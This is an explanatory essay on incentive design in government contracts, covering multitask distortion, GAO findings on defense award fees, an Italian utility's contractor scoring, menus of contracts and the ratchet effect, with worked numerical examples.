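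The problem shrinks as the tasks compete less for the contractor's effort. If the truck contractor had separate crews for repairs and prevention, and could expand one without shrinking the other, *k* would be zero and the best bonus on an exact count would return to $12,000. Sometimes measured work makes unmeasured work easier. A mechanic who already has an engine open for repair can inspect the parts around it with little extra effort. With *k* at −0.5, the best bonus rises to $18,000, which is more than the repairs are worth, because it also leads to more prevention.

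An official therefore needs to know which parts of a job draw on the same people, equipment and management time. The agency can also change which parts share these resources by dividing up the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and offer strong incentives only to the worker whose output it can measure. An agency could similarly split a job into two contracts, though it would then have to coordinate two firms.

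The same reasoning applies to contracts with no bonus. A firm fixed price gives the contractor the strongest possible incentive to cut costs. If officials can't check quality, they may do better to reimburse costs and accept a weaker incentive to save money. Holmstrom and Milgrom credited the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole with showing that concern for quality helps explain why governments use cost-plus contracts. The 2026 order that made fixed prices the default is therefore riskier for services whose quality officials can't easily inspect.

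Private firms seem to behave as the model predicts. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each additional dollar of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee also owns the restaurant's long-term value, and so has a reason not to run it down to raise this month's sales, which a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would lack. This evidence is suggestive at best, since franchisees and managers differ in other ways.

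### Precise measures that point the wrong way

A measure can be completely accurate and still reward the wrong work. George Baker, an economist at Harvard, made this argument in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992). In his model, the worker learns things on the job that the employer doesn't know, including when an action will raise the measure without adding much value. The truck mechanics, for example, can see which faults are quick to fix. If every repair counts equally, they will start with those, which breaks no rule, even when the Army most needs a truck with a cracked engine block.

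Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) distinguished distortion from noise. A measure is noisy if it moves for reasons outside the contractor's control, and distorted if the contractor's actions don't affect it in proportion to the value they create.

To compare the two defects, suppose that the tasks don't compete and the contractor does nothing without a bonus. Each week of repairs or prevention is worth $10,000, and *n* weeks on either task cost the contractor n²/2 thousand dollars. The ideal is ten weeks of each, which is worth $200,000 and costs $100,000, for a net gain of $100,000.

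The Army can pay for the number of repairs, which it counts exactly, or for the number of trucks still running six months later. The second measure depends equally on repairs and prevention, but also on weather, drivers and missions. Contractors dislike unpredictable pay, so the Army has to compensate them for the risk. The table gives the best result for each choice.

| Measure | Weeks of repairs | Weeks of prevention | Value | Cost of work | Cost of risk | Net gain |
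|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs, counted exactly | 10 | 0 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Trucks running, some noise | 8 | 8 | $160,000 | $64,000 | $16,000 | $80,000 |
| Trucks running, more noise | 5 | 5 | $100,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Trucks running, severe noise | 2.5 | 2.5 | $50,000 | $6,250 | $18,750 | $25,000 |

The noisy measure does better until the Army must pay the contractor as much for bearing risk as for the work itself. Beyond that point, the Army should count repairs and accept that it will get no prevention.

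The Army can reduce noise by averaging over more trucks or a longer period, but this does not reduce distortion. Past data can also mislead officials. Before the bonus existed, the contractors that completed the most repairs may also have had the most reliable trucks, because well-run firms did both well. A bonus on repairs gives every firm a reason to raise the repair count even if its trucks become no more reliable, and the old correlation may then disappear.

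### What defense award fees paid for

On one Navy shipbuilding contract, GAO found that half the award-fee money, $28m, depended on the contractor's management. The criteria included how responsive the firm was to its government customers, how accurate its contract proposals were and whether it delivered contract data on time.

These things have some value, since late data and sloppy proposals make a program harder to run. But a yard's senior managers have limited time, and answering the program office takes them away from the ship. GAO didn't report how the yard's managers divided their time, so the case shows that the measure was badly aligned but doesn't prove that effort moved. The model would still explain why officials elsewhere credited award fees with making managers more attentive, since the fees often rewarded attentiveness.

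The Missile Defense Agency tried paying for results on the Airborne Laser, an aircraft meant to shoot down missiles soon after launch. The contractor had received 95 percent of its available award fee during a series of cost increases and delays. In June 2002 the agency restructured the contract to tie the fee to a successful demonstration of the system by December 2004. The demonstration didn't happen in time, and the contractor received none of the $73.6m available.

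The new fee plan reflected the program's condition much more accurately than the old one, but it did not produce a working laser. In May 2004, seven months before the deadline, the department had restructured the contract again, raising the cost ceiling from about $2 billion to $3.6 billion and extending the work by more than three years. The contractor lost a fee of $73.6 million but could now bill up to $1.6 billion in further costs, so it is hard to tell how much losing the fee hurt it.

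A second missile defense contract, for the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD), used penalties as well as rewards. The contractor would receive $25m if one of the first two flight tests succeeded, and would credit the government $15m if the missile missed its target. GAO published its audit before it could report any test results. On a single test with those stakes, the contractor would expect to gain if its chance of a hit was above 37.5 percent.

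The flight-test money came from a special pool of $50m. The contract also had an ordinary award-fee pool of more than $524m, which depended on officials' judgment and had already paid out $275m. Less than a tenth of the total available fee depended on hitting a target in a test. Paying for hits also makes the design of the test more important, because hitting an easy target earns the contractor as much as hitting a realistic one. The buyer needs to set the test conditions before the contractor has a reason to argue about them.

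Sometimes a program notices a missing criterion only when the product has problems. The Cooperative Engagement Capability, a Navy system for sharing radar data between ships, at first had trouble working with the Aegis destroyer's combat system. The program then added award-fee criteria for how well the two worked together. GAO praised this approach, which also rewards a contractor for cooperating with other firms.

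GAO recommended that the department base award fees more on outcomes, and the department agreed. These cases support the recommendation as a way to stop paying for failure, but they are much weaker evidence that it would make programs succeed.

### An Italian utility that scored 136 things

The best evidence against the pessimistic reading of the multitask model comes from Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water around Rome. After several fatal accidents, Acea wanted its contractors to do safer and better work on the electricity grid, so it began scoring them. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Spagnolo and Pacini, 2016) examines the results.

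Acea's engineers listed 136 items for inspectors to pass or fail, 51 on safety and 85 on quality, and gave each a weight from 2 to 10. Every week the company sent teams of three randomly chosen inspectors to randomly chosen work sites. An average visit covered 34 items, since no site involved all 136. Acea combined each contractor's scores over the previous 12 months into an index between 0 and 1.

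The reward for a high index was a better chance of winning future work instead of a fee. Acea had awarded contracts on price alone, but it announced that price would now count for 75 percent of a bidder's total score and the index for 25 percent. Under those weights, a firm that raised its index from 0.25 to 0.90 could increase its bid by about 22 percent of the maximum price and keep the same total score.

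Inspectors started using the new system in October 2007, but until December 20 Acea told contractors only that it was modernizing its inspections. During those weeks, when contractors knew about the inspections but not the reward, they complied with about 25 percent of the items inspected. Compliance passed 80 percent before the first auction under the new rules, in May 2010, and then settled at about 90 percent until the data end in 2017.

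The table shows compliance in six of the study's 12 categories.

| Category | Average weight | Before the announcement | After it, before the new auctions | During the new auctions | After they ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 9.4 | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Execution of works | 8.8 | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Site regularity | 8.2 | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Documentation | 6.9 | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
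| Underground works | 6.0 | 40% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Works on joints | 5.7 | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Contractors responded to the weights. They were most likely to fail the high-weight items before the announcement and most likely to pass them afterward. They also improved faster on things that were cheap to fix, such as helmets and warning signs, than on machinery. But compliance on the low-weight items didn't fall seriously. On underground works, it more than doubled. On joints, which had the lowest average weight, it slipped from 100 to 96 percent and then recovered. That category had only 1,746 scores over ten years, so the dip may mean nothing.

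Decarolis and colleagues also found that cost overruns and delays, which did not count toward the score, did not get worse. After the announcement, Acea's customers had fewer blackouts and spent about 43 fewer minutes a year in long ones, compared with customers of other Italian distributors. Leakage from Acea's water network, which the new system did not cover, did not improve.

The contractors' bids also suggest that Acea didn't pay much for the change. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, found that discounts first rose by 6 to 7 percent of the maximum price, possibly because firms needed to win contracts to earn scores. Discounts fell back to about their earlier level once most firms had good scores, then rose again when the new auctions began. The paper concluded that compliance had improved at virtually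 no cost to the buyer.

Acea's success fits the multitask model better than it first appears to. The model predicts harm when valuable work goes unmeasured, and Acea tried to measure everything that mattered. Its engineers said this was why costs and delays didn't get worse. The low starting point probably helped too, because contractors that were failing three-quarters of their checks could improve a lot without taking effort from anything else. And many of the items checked, such as protective equipment and paperwork for machinery, take little effort away from careful electrical work.

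The study also has more evidence on safety than on quality. Quality items made up more than half of the list, but about 96 percent of the scores in the published breakdown by category were for safety. The blackout figures provide some evidence on quality, but they cover a single utility that changed its practices, and Acea's own investment in the grid could have affected them.

The later results also cannot show that the new auctions kept compliance high, because Acea used them for only about a year before it went back to awarding contracts on price. Its lawyers worried that European procurement rules did not allow a buyer to score the bidder instead of the bid, and Andreyanov and colleagues report that contractors strongly opposed the system. The inspections continued, and inspectors gained the power to stop work after serious violations. That threat may explain much of the good compliance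 after 2011.

### Process, output or outcome

Officials can pay for what a contractor does, what it produces or what the buyer gains as a result. On the truck contract, these would be inspections, trucks repaired and trucks still running months later. Contract writers usually call these three types process, output and outcome measures.

A process measure works well when the buyer already knows which actions lead to a good result. Acea knew that workers needed helmets, so it had no reason to wait for deaths, which are rare and depend partly on luck. The contractor bears little risk because it controls its own processes, and inspectors can give it feedback within days. But the process may have little connection to the result, as with the Navy's management criteria, or may stop being the right one when conditions change.

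How much the buyer knows about the work can therefore matter more than noise. Canice Prendergast argued in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) that the evidence only weakly supported economists' long-held expectation that employers would use less performance pay in uncertain work, where it exposes workers to more risk. He reasoned that employers in stable settings can tell workers what to do and check that they do it, while those in uncertain settings have to leave the choice to the worker and pay for results. Similarly, an agency buying a new kind of radar can't write a useful checklist for a design that nobody has worked out yet.

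Output measures are popular because the buyer can count results soon after the work is done. They suit standardized products whose quality is easy to check. Where quality varies, they encourage the contractor to produce more of whatever is easiest. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a brand that can pay a social media influencer per view or per conversion, such as a sale. Payment per view rewards posts that attract attention, whether or not anybody buys the product.

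Paying for outcomes also helps when the buyer can't foresee everything the contractor might do. Dütting and colleagues describe a finding by the economist Gabriel Carroll. If the buyer knows only some of the contractor's options, then under a broad range of assumptions the contract with the best guaranteed result for the buyer pays the contractor a fixed share of the value created.

Suppose the buyer pays the contractor 25 percent of the value it creates, and knows that the contractor could create $100,000 of value at a cost of $10,000, for a profit of $15,000. The contractor may prefer some trick, but only if the trick earns it at least $15,000 too. Since the contractor receives a quarter of the value, the trick must create at least $60,000, which guarantees the buyer at least $45,000. A bonus based on the number of repairs offers no such guarantee, because a trick that raises the count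 may create no value.

The guarantee depends on measuring the value itself, and public agencies often can't do that in time. A warship's worth becomes clear over decades, long after the builder has collected its fee. Even a six-month evaluation period can be too short for a development program. GAO found that quarterly evaluations worked on three contracts to renovate the Pentagon because progress on the building work was easy to see. It doubted that officials would learn much from such frequent evaluations of a long development effort.

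Outcomes also depend on the buyer. The Navy's program for an airborne mine-detecting laser began with a delivery incentive, but officials removed it because the government had caused delays. A contractor that expects such delays will either ask for more money to cover the risk or give the incentive little weight.

For most service contracts, an agency can reasonably base the largest part of the fee on an outcome that appears before the contract ends, and set minimum process standards for safety and anything else essential. The agency should also record at least one result that matters to it but does not affect the fee, as the Italian researchers did with blackouts. If the paid measure improves while the unpaid one gets worse, officials have good reason to suspect that the contractor has shifted its effort.

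## Setting and resetting targets: inflated baselines and the ratchet effect

A fee that depends on cost also gives the contractor a reason to pad its target cost. On the earlier contract, with a target cost of $100m, a target profit of $8m and a 30 percent contractor share, a contractor that pads the target by $10m earns an extra $3m without saving anything.

In practice the padding is often worth more than $3m. Coughlan and Gates (2009) point out in *Innovations in Defense Acquisition* that negotiators frequently set the fee as a percentage of the target cost, so a higher target raises the fee as well as the chance of beating the target. If target profit stays at 8 percent of target cost, it rises from $8m to $8.8m, and the contractor gains $3.8m in total. If the ceiling price stays at 120 percent of target cost, it rises from $120m to $132m, which protects the contractor against a large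 overrun. At a final cost of $125m, a contractor with the unpadded target loses $5m, while one with the padded target makes $4.3m.

### Why officials struggle to spot padding

Officials can challenge the contractor's figure with their own estimate of what the job should cost, using independent estimators and records of similar projects. But only the contractor knows which people and equipment it plans to assign, and so what it expects to spend. If its proposal is $10m above the official estimate, the contractor may be padding the proposal, or the estimate may be too low.

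Some of the extra may also be reasonable. Wang and San Miguel (2011), in *Unintended Consequences of Advocating Use of Fixed-Price Contracts in Defense Acquisition Practice*, argue that a contractor would quote more than it expects to spend both to be compensated for the risk of an overrun and to profit from knowing more than the buyer. Both appear in a proposal as extra labor hours or a larger allowance for rework. A contractor that adds $10m can attribute all of it to the risk that a supplier will fail, and officials have no good way to check how much of it that risk justifies.

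A job that finishes on target may still have had a padded target, because the contractor can spend the padding. With a 30 percent share, it gives up only 30 cents of profit for each extra dollar it charges to the job. If a dollar spent keeping idle engineers employed is worth 40 cents to the rest of its business, it will keep them on. It can also save its best people for other work and staff the job with what Coughlan and Gates call the "B-Team".

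Analysts can sometimes detect padding across many contracts, as Fisher's RAND study (1968) did with 1,007 Air Force contracts. An official negotiating a single contract can't see such a pattern and needs detailed knowledge of the product to detect padding.

The officials who saved $42m on the Patriot PAC-3 missile had that knowledge from their cost model for the previous production contract. Such a model usually breaks the product into parts and labor, and predicts how much cheaper each unit should become as workers repeat the job. An official can then ask why an assembly needs 400 hours when the last batch needed 300.

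The PAC-3 is only one case, and GAO relied on the officials' own account of what had produced the saving. The method also needs cost data from an earlier contract, so it can't help with the first version of a new design. Relying on the contractor's past costs creates another problem, because any saving the contractor makes now will tighten its next target.

### Letting the contractor choose its own target

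If officials have no cost history, they can offer a menu of contracts and infer what the contractor knows about its costs from the one it chooses. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) gives the standard version. The menu pairs a tight target with a large contractor share of savings and overruns, and a loose target with a small share. A contractor that expects low costs should choose the large share because it expects to gain from the savings, while one that expects high costs should choose the small share to limit its losses from overruns.

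Suppose officials think the job will cost either $90m or $110m, and only the contractor knows which. They offer two contracts.

| Contract | Target cost | Target fee | Contractor's share | Profit if the job costs $90m | Profit if the job costs $110m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | $90m | $10m | 50% | $10m | $0 |
| Loose | $110m | $5m | 20% | $9m | $5m |

The low-cost contractor picks the tight contract and the high-cost contractor picks the loose one. The government pays a total of $100m if the contractor is low-cost and $115m if it is high-cost. If it had offered only the usual 30 percent share and $8m fee, and accepted a target of $110m to be safe, it would have paid $104m or $118m.

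The menu works because the tight contract's target fee is between $4m and $10m higher than the loose contract's. If the gap were less than $4m, which is 20 percent of the $20m difference between the target costs, the low-cost contractor would take the loose contract and collect its share of an easy saving. If it were more than $10m, which is 50 percent of that difference, the high-cost contractor would take the tight contract and pay its share of the overrun out of the bigger fee.

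The government still pays extra because the contractor knows its own costs and the government doesn't. A low-cost contractor can always earn $9m by choosing the loose contract, so any menu that includes that contract must let it earn at least that much. The high-cost contractor earns $5m, and economists call the $4m difference an information rent. The government can shrink the rent by lowering the share on the loose contract. At 10 percent, the low-cost contractor could earn only $7m by pretending to have high costs, and at zero it could earn only $5m. But a high-cost contractor with no share has no reason to economize, so the government must accept some waste from high-cost contractors in order to pay low-cost ones less.

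Officials can extend the menu to any number of rows using the geometry that Evans (2010) explains. A curve shows the contractor's fee for each expected cost. The fee falls as cost rises, but more slowly at higher costs. Each contract on the menu is a straight line that touches this curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. A contractor therefore does best by choosing the line that touches the curve at the cost it actually expects.

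Coughlan and Gates built a 15-row menu of this kind for a job that might cost between $2.6m and $5.4m. When the target falls between neighboring rows, the target fee rises by that reduction multiplied by the average of the two rows' shares. The table shows what a contractor would earn on three of the rows if the job cost $4m.

| Target the contractor chooses | Target fee | Contractor's share | Fee at a cost of $4m |
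|---|---|---|---|
| $3m | $1,260,000 | 55% | $710,000 |
| $4m | $772,500 | 42.5% | $772,500 |
| $5m | $410,000 | 30% | $710,000 |

Choosing a target that is $1m too high or too low costs the contractor $62,500. But the fee for an honest target is 19 percent of cost, and a contractor that could do the job for $2.6m would receive $1.49m, or 57 percent. Few officials would want to defend fees that high to an auditor. Coughlan and Gates acknowledged that the theory set no upper limit on the fee, and the working version of their tool restricts the range of targets to fit a budget.

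Wang and San Miguel proposed a formula with more ordinary fees. The contractor names a target cost *T*, and the government chooses a constant *N*:

target fee = N ÷ T

contractor's share = N ÷ T²

*An Economic Analysis on Risk Sharing, Incentivization, and Defense Procurement Contract Design* (Miller and Clift, 2025) includes a worked example with a target of 100 and a target fee of 10 percent. If the amounts are in millions of dollars, *N* is 1,000, and a contractor that expects to spend $100m earns the most by reporting that figure.

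But the penalty for padding is small. If the contractor claims $115m and then spends $100m, it earns $9.83m instead of $10m, a loss of only $170,000. The higher target also lowers its share from 10 percent to 7.6 percent, so overruns reduce its fee by less. If the job costs $120m, the padded target leaves it about $320,000 better off than the honest one. A cautious contractor might give up $170,000 for that protection. Because the formula sets the share equal to the fee rate, a low fee also means a weak incentive to save. A contractor that keeps 10 cents of each dollar saved will ignore any improvement that costs it more than 10 cents per dollar saved.

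To give the contractor a large share and keep it honest under either menu, the buyer must therefore offer very large fees for tight targets. If the fees are modest, the contractor has less reason to save money and little to lose by padding the target.

### Have menus worked?

Stefan Reichelstein's *Constructing Incentive Schemes for Government Contracts* (1992) describes an attempt to apply menus to German defense contracts, and the formula Wang and San Miguel use draws on it. But the American proposals rely on worked tables rather than cost data from German contractors. Thirty-three years after Reichelstein, Miller and Clift still called for future research to test the idea on real weapons programs and to check whether contractors offered such a menu would choose rationally. The German work is a reason to run a trial in the United States, but American officials can't use it to estimate how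 much money to expect from one.

Utility regulators have used menus more. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) describes a practical version that British regulators adopted. A regulator usually has several similar companies to compare and sets terms for years at a time, while a defense buyer may have one contractor and a design that nobody has built before. Experience with utilities therefore shows that a public body can run a menu, but it is weaker evidence that one would work for a new missile.

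A simpler menu may capture most of the benefit. *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, by Chu and Sappington, describes William Rogerson's finding that, in a plausible setting, a choice between one fixed-price contract and one cost-reimbursement contract can secure at least three-quarters of the gains from the best possible menu. Daniel Garrett found that the same pair also minimizes the buyer's worst-case expected payment when the buyer doesn't know the contractor's preferences.

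In the $90m or $110m example, officials could let the contractor choose between a fixed price of $96m and reimbursement of costs plus a $5m fee. The low-cost contractor would take the fixed price and make $6m. The high-cost contractor would lose $14m at that price, so it would choose reimbursement. Officials would need only two familiar contract types and no share ratio. But the contractor on reimbursement would have no financial reason to hold its costs at $110m.

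The option of reimbursement also keeps high-cost contractors from walking away. Miller and Clift note that Boeing has said it will no longer bid on fixed-price development contracts, after losses that included about $7 billion on the KC-46 tanker aircraft. But under the 2026 order, an agency would generally need its head's approval to include the reimbursement option in a large production or service contract. That may discourage officials from offering the choice where the buyer could learn the most from it.

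It can also be reasonable not to use menus at all. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, which models contracts in private construction, argues that plain fixed-price and cost-plus contracts are popular because it is costly to design a project fully and to renegotiate when the design changes. On a complex project, the buyer may save more by making changes easy than by getting a better cost estimate. A menu is most useful when officials know what they want and are mainly unsure what it will cost.

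### How a reset target discourages savings

Many contracts cover several years, and many contractors repeatedly sell the same product to the same agency. Officials use each year's costs to set the next target. Contractors know this, so they have a reason to hold back on cutting costs. Students of Soviet planning named this the ratchet effect, because factories that beat their quota received a higher one the next year.

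Suppose a contractor can reorganize its production line, which would cost it $1m a year and lower the cost of the job by $10m a year for five years. The contractor keeps 30 percent of the savings and can't bill the government for the reorganization. If the target stays fixed, the contractor nets $3m − $1m = $2m a year, or $10m over the five years.

Now suppose officials lower the target by $10m after the first year. The contractor still makes $2m in year one. From then on it earns nothing extra for the lower cost, but it must keep spending $1m a year to hold costs down, because letting them rise would cost it $3m. Over five years it nets

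$3m − (5 × $1m) = −$2m

and so it doesn't reorganize the line in year one.

If the contractor knows that officials will reset the target only once, it may hold back until they have done so and then start saving. The last column of the table shows how much the government saves over five years under each policy if the contractor chooses the timing that suits it best.

| When officials reset the target | Contractor's net gain if it starts in year one | Its best alternative | What it does | Government saves |
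|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $10m | $8m, starting in year two | Starts at once | $35m |
| Once, after year four | $7m | $5m, starting in year two | Starts at once | $38m |
| Once, after year two | $1m | $6m, starting in year three | Waits two years | $21m |
| Once, after year one | −$2m | $8m, starting in year two | Waits one year | $28m |
| Every year | −$2m | $2m, starting in year five | Waits four years | $7m |

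Annual resets are by far the worst policy for the government here, although they look the toughest. They don't stop every improvement, because if the reorganization cost $1m once and then needed no further effort, the contractor would make $2m even with an immediate reset. They do the most damage when the contractor has to keep working to sustain the saving, or when the improvement costs more than the contractor's share of one year's saving.

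Economists had worked out the effect of gradual resets by 1980, when Martin Weitzman published *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Suppose that each year officials move the target by a fraction *λ* of the gap between the target and actual performance. A contractor with share *s* that saves an extra dollar this year gains *s* now but faces tighter targets in later years. If it discounts future money at rate *r* and expects the work to continue indefinitely, the later losses are worth sλ ÷ (r + λ) today. Its real share of the saving is therefore

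effective share = s × r ÷ (r + λ)

With a 30 percent share, a 10 percent discount rate and a target that closes half the gap each year, the effective share is only 5 percent. This gives the contractor a very weak incentive, although an official reading the contract would think it was strong.

In Weitzman's model, the buyer follows a mechanical rule. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole, 1985) models a buyer that sets each new target in its own best interest, given what it has learned. This is closer to what a contracting officer does, so the problem doesn't depend on officials being foolish. Once the contractor has shown that it can do the job for $90m, paying it as if the cost were $100m looks like a waste of public money.

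### Why menus fail when contracts repeat

Repeated contracting also undermines the menu of contracts, because a contractor that picks the tight target reveals to the buyer that its costs are low. Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their earlier model to a second period and found that the buyer can no longer get every contractor to reveal its cost at the outset, unless the buyer can commit not to use what it learns.

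The two-row menu shows why. Suppose a contractor expecting to spend $90m takes the tight contract and earns $10m. For the next contract, officials set the target at $90m and pay only the $5m fee that a high-cost contractor would get. Over the two contracts, the contractor makes $15m.

The contractor could instead take the loose contract first and hide its low cost by spending an extra $20m on spare staff and new equipment, which raises its cost to $110m. It then earns a $5m fee. If the extra spending is worth $3m to the rest of its business, it makes $8m. It makes another $10m by taking the tight contract the second time, for a total of $18m. Hiding its low cost is now more profitable than revealing it, and the government has reimbursed most of the $20m wasted on hiding it.

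Officials could raise the fee on the first tight contract to make honesty worthwhile. The fee would have to exceed $13m with two contracts in prospect and $16m with three. Above $16m, high-cost contractors would want the tight contract too. One could accept it, lose $10m of the fee to its overrun, keep more than $6m and decline the next job. Laffont and Tirole call this taking the money and running. The more future work there is, the more the buyer must pay for honesty on the first contract, and the more attractive that contract becomes to high-cost contractors.

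The same caution can affect bidding. *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Procurement* models buyers that write incomplete contracts and renegotiate later. Suppliers are careful about what their first bids reveal about their costs, because the buyer can use that information in the renegotiation. An agency that leaves the difficult terms for later may therefore learn less from the initial bidding.

### The evidence that contractors hold back

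The best evidence on the ratchet effect comes from outside government contracting. For *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), Gary Charness, Peter Kuhn and Marie Claire Villeval ran a laboratory experiment in which people played firms and workers. Without competition, workers restricted their output because they expected firms to respond to high output with worse terms. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers. Workers have less to fear from revealing their ability when they can leave, and they may lose the job to someone else if they hold back.

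In *Target Ratcheting and Effort Reduction* (2011), Jan Bouwens and Peter Kroos found a similar pattern among retail store managers. Managers who had sold well in the first three quarters of the year reduced their sales performance in the last quarter, when another strong result would have raised their next target. This evidence is useful because the managers were doing their real jobs for real pay. But a store manager can ease off within weeks, while a weapons maker may need years to change its costs.

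If the laboratory result carries over, major weapons programs should be especially vulnerable, because they have so little competition. Wang and San Miguel cite figures showing that single-source contracts rose from 76 percent of spending on major defense programs in 2004 to 87 percent in 2008. A sole supplier has no rival to expose its true costs, and the government can't easily replace it.

There is very little direct evidence from government contracts. In the Patriot program, officials did what the theory assumes and used earlier production costs to negotiate lower prices on later batches. But the program doesn't show that the contractor held back savings in response. The contractor's costs on the earlier fixed-price contracts came in below the agreed amounts despite the prospect of tougher terms. It might have saved even more without that prospect, or it might not have expected the Army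 to use the cost records so well.

Buyers have reopened unfavorable terms in other settings too. Streb (2009), in *Negotiating contract types and contract clauses in the German construction industry*, studied building contracts under the Nazi government. Early in the Second World War, firms persuaded procurement agencies to reimburse their costs or to add a risk premium to fixed prices. Later, the agencies began renegotiating to cut the firms' extraordinary profits. The case shows why a contractor might doubt a buyer's promise to leave a profitable deal alone, although a wartime dictatorship is a poor guide to how a modern agency treats its suppliers.

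Holding back is hard to detect because a contractor who postpones an improvement leaves no false invoice for an auditor to examine. One possible test would compare contracts that have a reset date fixed in advance with similar contracts that have no reset. If costs stay high until the reset date and drop soon afterward, and such drops are less common on the other contracts, the ratchet is a likely cause.

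American defense programs also loosen their goals. In a 2005 audit, GAO counted 14 new baselines for the F/A-22 fighter, whose research and development costs had grown by $10.2 billion, and three for a missile-warning satellite system whose costs had nearly doubled. A new program baseline doesn't automatically change the target in a contract. But if a contractor expects officials to loosen its target after an overrun, it has less reason to avoid one, just as it has less reason to save if it expects them to tighten the target afterward. If a program does both, the contractor has very little reason to control costs, whatever the contract's share ratio.

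### When officials should reset a target

Promising never to reset the target would remove the ratchet, but it can be expensive. In the five-year example, the government would pay $15m in extra profit for effort that cost the contractor $5m. That is still a good deal, since the government saves $35m. The promise looks much worse if the original target was too high. A contractor that padded its target by $10m would also collect $15m over five years without any extra effort, as would one whose costs fell by $10m a year because steel became cheaper.

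Officials who see a $10m underrun after the first year often can't tell whether padding, luck or effort caused it. They should reset the target at once if the cause is padding or luck, but if it is effort, the contractor and others watching will learn from an early reset not to try again. Quick resets don't reliably remove padding either. A contractor that expects a single reset after year one can spend up to its padded target that year, giving up $3m, and then collect $3m in each of the next four years.

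A partial reset can reduce both problems. *Contract Geometry Best Practices* (Braxton, 2017) lists a fixed-price incentive contract with "successive" targets among the types in the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The two sides agree on an initial target and a point in production at which they will negotiate a firm one, using what they have learned from early costs. A formula in the contract raises the target profit if the firm target cost is lower than the initial one, so the contractor keeps part of its reward for revealing that the job costs less than the initial target.

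This improves the annual resets that worked so badly before. Each year officials lower the target to the previous year's cost, but they permanently add 15 percent of the reduction to the contractor's yearly profit. A contractor that reorganizes its line right away nets $2m in the first year and $500,000 in each of the next four, for a total of $4m. Waiting until year two would earn it $3.5m and waiting until year five only $2m, so it starts at once. The government saves $41m, more than under any policy in the table. A contractor with $10m of padding also does best by revealing it immediately. It still makes $9m in unearned profit, compared with $15m under a fixed target.

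The right percentage depends on how much the contractor's effort costs, which officials don't know, so they shouldn't treat 15 percent as a rule. They also have to make the promise believable. Coughlan and Gates report the general finding that buyers do better when they can commit to the original terms, even if both sides would later like to renegotiate. A contracting officer may intend to leave a target alone but then move to another post, and the successor will face questions about why the contractor is making so much money. The promise is safer written into the contract, for example as priced options that fix each later year's target before work begins.

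Officials can also reset targets using information that the contractor doesn't control. If the contract adjusts the target by a published steel index, the government recovers the gain from cheaper steel and the contractor keeps its reward for using less steel. An agency with several suppliers can base each one's new target on the costs of the others, so that no firm tightens its own target by saving money. This works only if the firms do similar work and don't coordinate, and a sole-source weapons program has no other suppliers to compare. In that case, officials can at least set the date and formula for any reset in the original contract. Buyers of AI services will also need to do this when a vendor's costs may change quickly.

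## Scoring the work and paying the fee

Once work is under way, officials decide how well the contractor is doing and how much fee it has earned. An award fee leaves this to their judgment, and American defense officials have usually judged generously.

The best evidence is GAO's 2005 audit, which found that the median contract paid 90 percent of its available award fee. The auditors started with 597 defense contracts that had award or incentive fees. Each was active at some point in fiscal years 1999 to 2003 and included at least one order, modification or other action worth $10m or more. The auditors sampled 93 of them, taking the 12 largest and choosing the other 81 at random. Of these, 66 had award fees, and 63 had complete payment records. From those records, GAO estimated that the Defense Department had paid about $8 billion in award fees across all 597 contracts.

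Officials seldom gave a low score even for a single evaluation period. The 63 contracts had 572 periods between them, and the median payment was 93 percent of the fee available for the period. GAO estimated that officials paid 70 percent or less in only 9 percent of periods, and nothing in 1 percent.

Many plans also paid well for ordinary work. In the sample, 53 contracts offered some of the fee for performance rated acceptable, average, expected, good or satisfactory, with 40 different payment ranges for those ratings. Some plans paid contractors that had not met all of the contract's minimum requirements. Six of the eight fixed-price contracts with award fees paid at least half of the fee for satisfactory work, although the price already included a normal profit.

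Poor administration doesn't seem to explain the high scores. Officials told GAO that 91 percent of award-fee contracts had designated performance monitors and that board members had received training on 88 percent of them. They thought 95 percent of the plans described the ratings clearly enough to tell them apart. If these answers are even roughly right, more training and clearer definitions would not have made the scores much stricter.

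### Large fees on troubled programs

GAO compared the fees with the results on four large development programs: the Comanche helicopter, two fighter aircraft (the F/A-22 and the Joint Strike Fighter), and a group of missile-warning satellites called the Space-Based Infrared System High (SBIRS High). The fees in the table went to each program's main contractor.

| Program | Growth in development cost | Delay | Award fee paid | Share of available fee |
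|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche | $3.7 billion (41%) | 33 months | $202.5m | 85% |
| F/A-22 | $10.2 billion (47%) | 27 months | $848.7m | 91% |
| Joint Strike Fighter | $10.1 billion (30%) | 11 months | $494.0m | 100% |
| SBIRS High | $3.7 billion (99.5%) | More than 12 months | $160.4m | 74% |

The four contractors received $1.7 billion in all. Officials took some account of results, since the contractor on the program whose costs nearly doubled received the smallest share of its available fee, 74 percent. But that contract's fee pool was unusually large, at 20 percent of contract value, so the payout came to about 15 percent of contract value. With the more typical 7 percent pool, even a contractor with perfect scores would earn less than half that share.

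### How rollover produced a perfect score

The Joint Strike Fighter's 100 percent does not mean that officials gave the contractor full marks. The program moved all of the fee that the contractor failed to earn into a reserve pool, where it could earn the money later. GAO calculated the share paid as

share paid = fee paid so far ÷ (total pool − fee the contractor could still earn)

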